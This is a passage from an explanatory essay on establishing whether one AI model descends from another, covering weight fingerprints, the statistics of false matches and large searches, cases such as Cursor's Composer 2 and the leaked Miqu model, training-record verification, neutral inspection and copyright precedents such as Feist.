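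Another approach uses no test inputs. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) calculates a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of a model's attention weights, which leaves the accuser no questions or images to rig. An accuser could still present a modified copy of the rival's weights as an older original, so this kind of fingerprint also needs dated commitments.

### What a match is worth

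If a test shows a match and nobody has tampered with anything, the probability that one model descends from the other depends on how often the test matches unrelated models and how likely descent was before the test.

In its benchmark, modelDNA had no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs. That doesn't show that its false positive rate is zero. If the rate is *r* and the pairs are independent, the chance of 107 correct results is (1 − *r*)<sup>107</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the benchmark can't rule out with 95% confidence:

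(1 − *r*)<sup>107</sup> = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 2.8%

At a false-positive rate of 2.8%, a match multiplies the odds of descent by at most about 36 (1/0.028), the figure for a tool that never misses a real descendant. The true false-positive rate may be much lower, which would make the multiplier much higher, but this benchmark can't establish that.

Now imagine 1,000 suspect models, of which one really descends from the accuser's. The test flags that one and about 28 of the other 999. Only one of the 29 flagged models is a descendant, so the probability that any one of them is comes to about 3.5%. The same calculation in odds is

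(1/999) × 36 = 0.036

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test:

| Probability of descent before the test | After a match that multiplies the odds by 36 | After a match that multiplies them by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. The right figure may be lower for a model picked at random and is surely higher for a company whose released code contains the other company's copyright notice.

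Showing that a match multiplies the odds of descent by 1,000 would take tests on about 3,000 pairs of unrelated models with no false matches. Raising the probability of descent from 1 in 1,000 to 95% would take about 57,000 such pairs, also with no false matches.

Even the multiplier of 36 is generous, because the 107 pairs are not independent. Bin Adil and Aamir built them from only about 21 models, so one unusual model could affect many pairs. If the benchmark were equivalent to only 21 independent pairs, the highest plausible false positive rate would be 13% and the multiplier would be about 7.5. A match would then raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to less than 1%.

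The tool also reports a probability with each match, such as 0.94, which a reader could easily mistake for the probability that the suspect model is a descendant. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the formula for this number to synthetic models, so it doesn't account for the facts of the particular dispute. They recommend relying on the tool's rankings and cutoffs more than on the exact probabilities. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed descendant, and their reports say only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's.

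### Why an exact p-value is not certainty

Zhu and colleagues' test of unit order doesn't need a sample of unrelated model pairs, because its false positive rate has been proved mathematically. But even a p-value of 10<sup>−308</sup> does not give the probability that the accused is innocent.

The p-value covers coincidence but not mistaken assumptions, such as random starts that were not independent or a file with the wrong label. (Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, breaks the simplest version of the proof, so Zhu and colleagues provide a more general one.)

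Let *e* be the chance that a failed assumption makes two unrelated models match. Then

chance of a false match ≈ *e* + *p*

If *e* is 1 in 10,000, the multiplier is about 10,000 whether *p* is 10<sup>−20</sup> or 10<sup>−308</sup>, and it raises a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to 91%. That is far better than 3.5%, but it still leaves a 9% chance that the accusation is false.

The value of *e* here is a guess, but such mistakes happen. Some public Pythia models, for example, have wrongly labeled random starts. To reduce *e*, an investigator could download both models again from their official sources, have a second team repeat the test with its own code, and check that unrelated models of the same shape don't match under the same procedure.

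### Searching many models for a match

An accuser who searches a whole public site runs many more risks of a false match than one who tests a single named suspect. modelDNA compares each suspect with up to 37 base models. If each comparison had a false positive rate of 2.8% and the errors were independent, a model unrelated to all 37 would have about a 65% chance of matching at least one. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 4%.

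The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026. To search all of them with at most a 5% chance of any false match, a company would need a false positive rate of

0.05 / 2,900,000 = 1.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>

for each one. An exact test can reach this easily if its assumptions hold. Demonstrating such a low rate by trial would take more than 170 million independent pairs, and there aren't enough separately trained models in the world to supply them.

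A search also tends to turn up models that nobody had any other reason to suspect, so the starting probability of theft is low for each of them. It is better to treat a match from a search as a lead and then run a different kind of test on that model. The accuser should also disclose how many models and how many kinds of measurement the search covered.

### From descent to theft

Even certain proof that one model descends from another doesn't prove theft. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer discovered the connection within hours, without needing a fingerprint, because Cursor's API traffic contained the model's identifier in plain text. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built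 on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor then confirmed the connection and said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2.

Composer 2 descends from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi, and Cursor had Moonshot's permission to use them. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was using Kimi through another company's platform under "an authorized commercial partnership". Without that information, the undisclosed base and large amount of extra training might look like a thief's attempt to hide a copy.

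Miqu-70B, which Zhu and colleagues matched to Llama 2, does descend from it. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mistral trained the model from Llama 2, which Meta had released for others to build on. But Miqu was public only because of a leak. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of one of its early customers had released it. The weights released without authorization were Mistral's, and the match with Llama 2 is no evidence of that release, because Miqu would have matched Llama 2 equally well if Mistral had published it.

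The leaked file was quantized and carried a watermark. A watermark unique to each customer could have identified the source of the leak, but none of the reports explains how Mistral traced it.

Two models can also match because both were built from the same open base model. If the test examines only outputs, a match could also occur because the suspect service passes its customers' questions to another company's model. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot was doing this, presenting Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's. If so, a test of those answers would show an almost perfect match with Claude even though Moonshot had none of Claude's weights.

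*In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) collects that allegation and several others. The Chinese robotics startup JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling its systems and copying the look of its website. Apple had sued OpenAI in July, claiming that OpenAI took company secrets to help its hardware business, and OpenAI denied wrongdoing. People called all of these theft, but nobody was accused of copying a model's weights, so no weight test could settle them.

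### Access records and training records

If a model's weights are private, an accuser needs to explain how the suspect could have obtained them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and even a four-bit copy takes up 35. A transfer that large may appear in the company's storage and network records, along with the account responsible. If such records raised the probability of copying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, even a test with a multiplier of only 36 would raise it to 97%. Unlike markers, the records can also provide evidence about whether the copying was permitted. They matter much less for an openly released model, because anyone could have downloaded it.

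The accused can respond with training records, as Upstage did in the Solar dispute. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how a third party could check whether such records are genuine. The developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. Small variations in the hardware prevent an exact match, so the verifier calculates

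error = |*Ŵ* − *W*<sub>2</sub>| / average of |*Ŵ* − *W*<sub>1</sub>| and |*W*<sub>2</sub> − *W*<sub>1</sub>|

where *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are two successive checkpoints, *Ŵ* is the verifier's result, and the vertical bars mean distance. If both versions moved a distance of 10 from *W*<sub>1</sub> and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. A large error suggests that the developer invented the checkpoint or misreported the training.

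Retraining takes so much computing that the verifier can repeat only a few stretches of the training. Another check takes less computing and relies on the fact that a model briefly fits a text unusually well just after training on it. For each text, the verifier subtracts the model's loss on that text from its average loss on texts that were not in the training data. If the average stays at 3.0 and the loss on one training text drops from 3.0 to 2.8, the difference rises from 0 to 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, the average difference was largest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the texts. Made-up checkpoints are unlikely to show the same pattern. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original training.

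The first checkpoint matters most in a dispute about descent, because a training record can be accurate throughout and still start from somebody else's weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, raises the same concern about developers who secretly pretrain on other data first. Statistical checks that the starting weights look random are too loose to stop a determined cheat. Choi and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to a random seed before training, so that the verifier can generate the starting weights independently. Developers who did not do so can't make that commitment after an accusation.

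Choi and colleagues say their checks caught every attack known at the time but are not provably secure. A fake record would still be much harder to produce than a disguised copy, because it must agree with the data, the code and the checkpoints wherever the verifier might test it.

These records can also help show which model came first. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, describes them as a possible proof of ownership because they contain details "which only the original model trainer would know". If B descends from A, A's developer should have checkpoints that lead from random weights to the markers the two models share. B's developer would have those early checkpoints only if it had stolen them too.

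### Inspection by a neutral party

Companies rarely want to show their weights to a competitor, so many disputes have to rely on outputs, which are weaker evidence. A neutral expert could examine both models in confidence and publish only the results. Courts already make similar arrangements for secret source code. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep the material secure, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy.

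The two sides should agree on the tests, the cutoffs and the unrelated models to use for comparison before the expert sees any results. The expert should also check whether both models descend from a common open base.

The expert must also confirm that the public service runs on the submitted files, since a dishonest company could submit a different model. Finlayson and colleagues' output signatures would work well for this if the company gave the expert enough detail about the API's token probabilities or rankings.

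### Shared errors in copyright law

Courts have long had to judge similar claims of copying in books, maps and directories. Witnesses to copying are rare, so in American copyright cases the accuser usually shows that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features that independent authors would be unlikely to produce. Shared errors are especially good evidence because two mapmakers are unlikely to invent the same nonexistent street, whereas accurate maps of a town should agree even if neither was copied. Some publishers plant false entries to detect copying.

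Defendants usually dispute the premises about markers by arguing that they made the same error independently, which is likely for a common misspelling, or that both works took it from an older source. The shared misreadings of bamboo slips in the Llama3-V case were persuasive because neither explanation was plausible.

Shared errors are weaker evidence of copying for model weights than for books. An error in a book is part of the text that someone allegedly copied, but an error in a model's answers is only a product of its weights, and distillation can reproduce it without copying them. The order of a model's hidden units is a closer equivalent to the nonexistent street on a map, because it is an arbitrary feature of the weights themselves.

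Proof of copying may not be enough to win a lawsuit. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), Rural had put some fictitious listings in its telephone directory to detect copying, and four of them appeared in Feist's directory. Although this showed that Feist had copied from Rural, the US Supreme Court ruled for Feist because an alphabetical list of names and telephone numbers was not original enough for copyright to protect.
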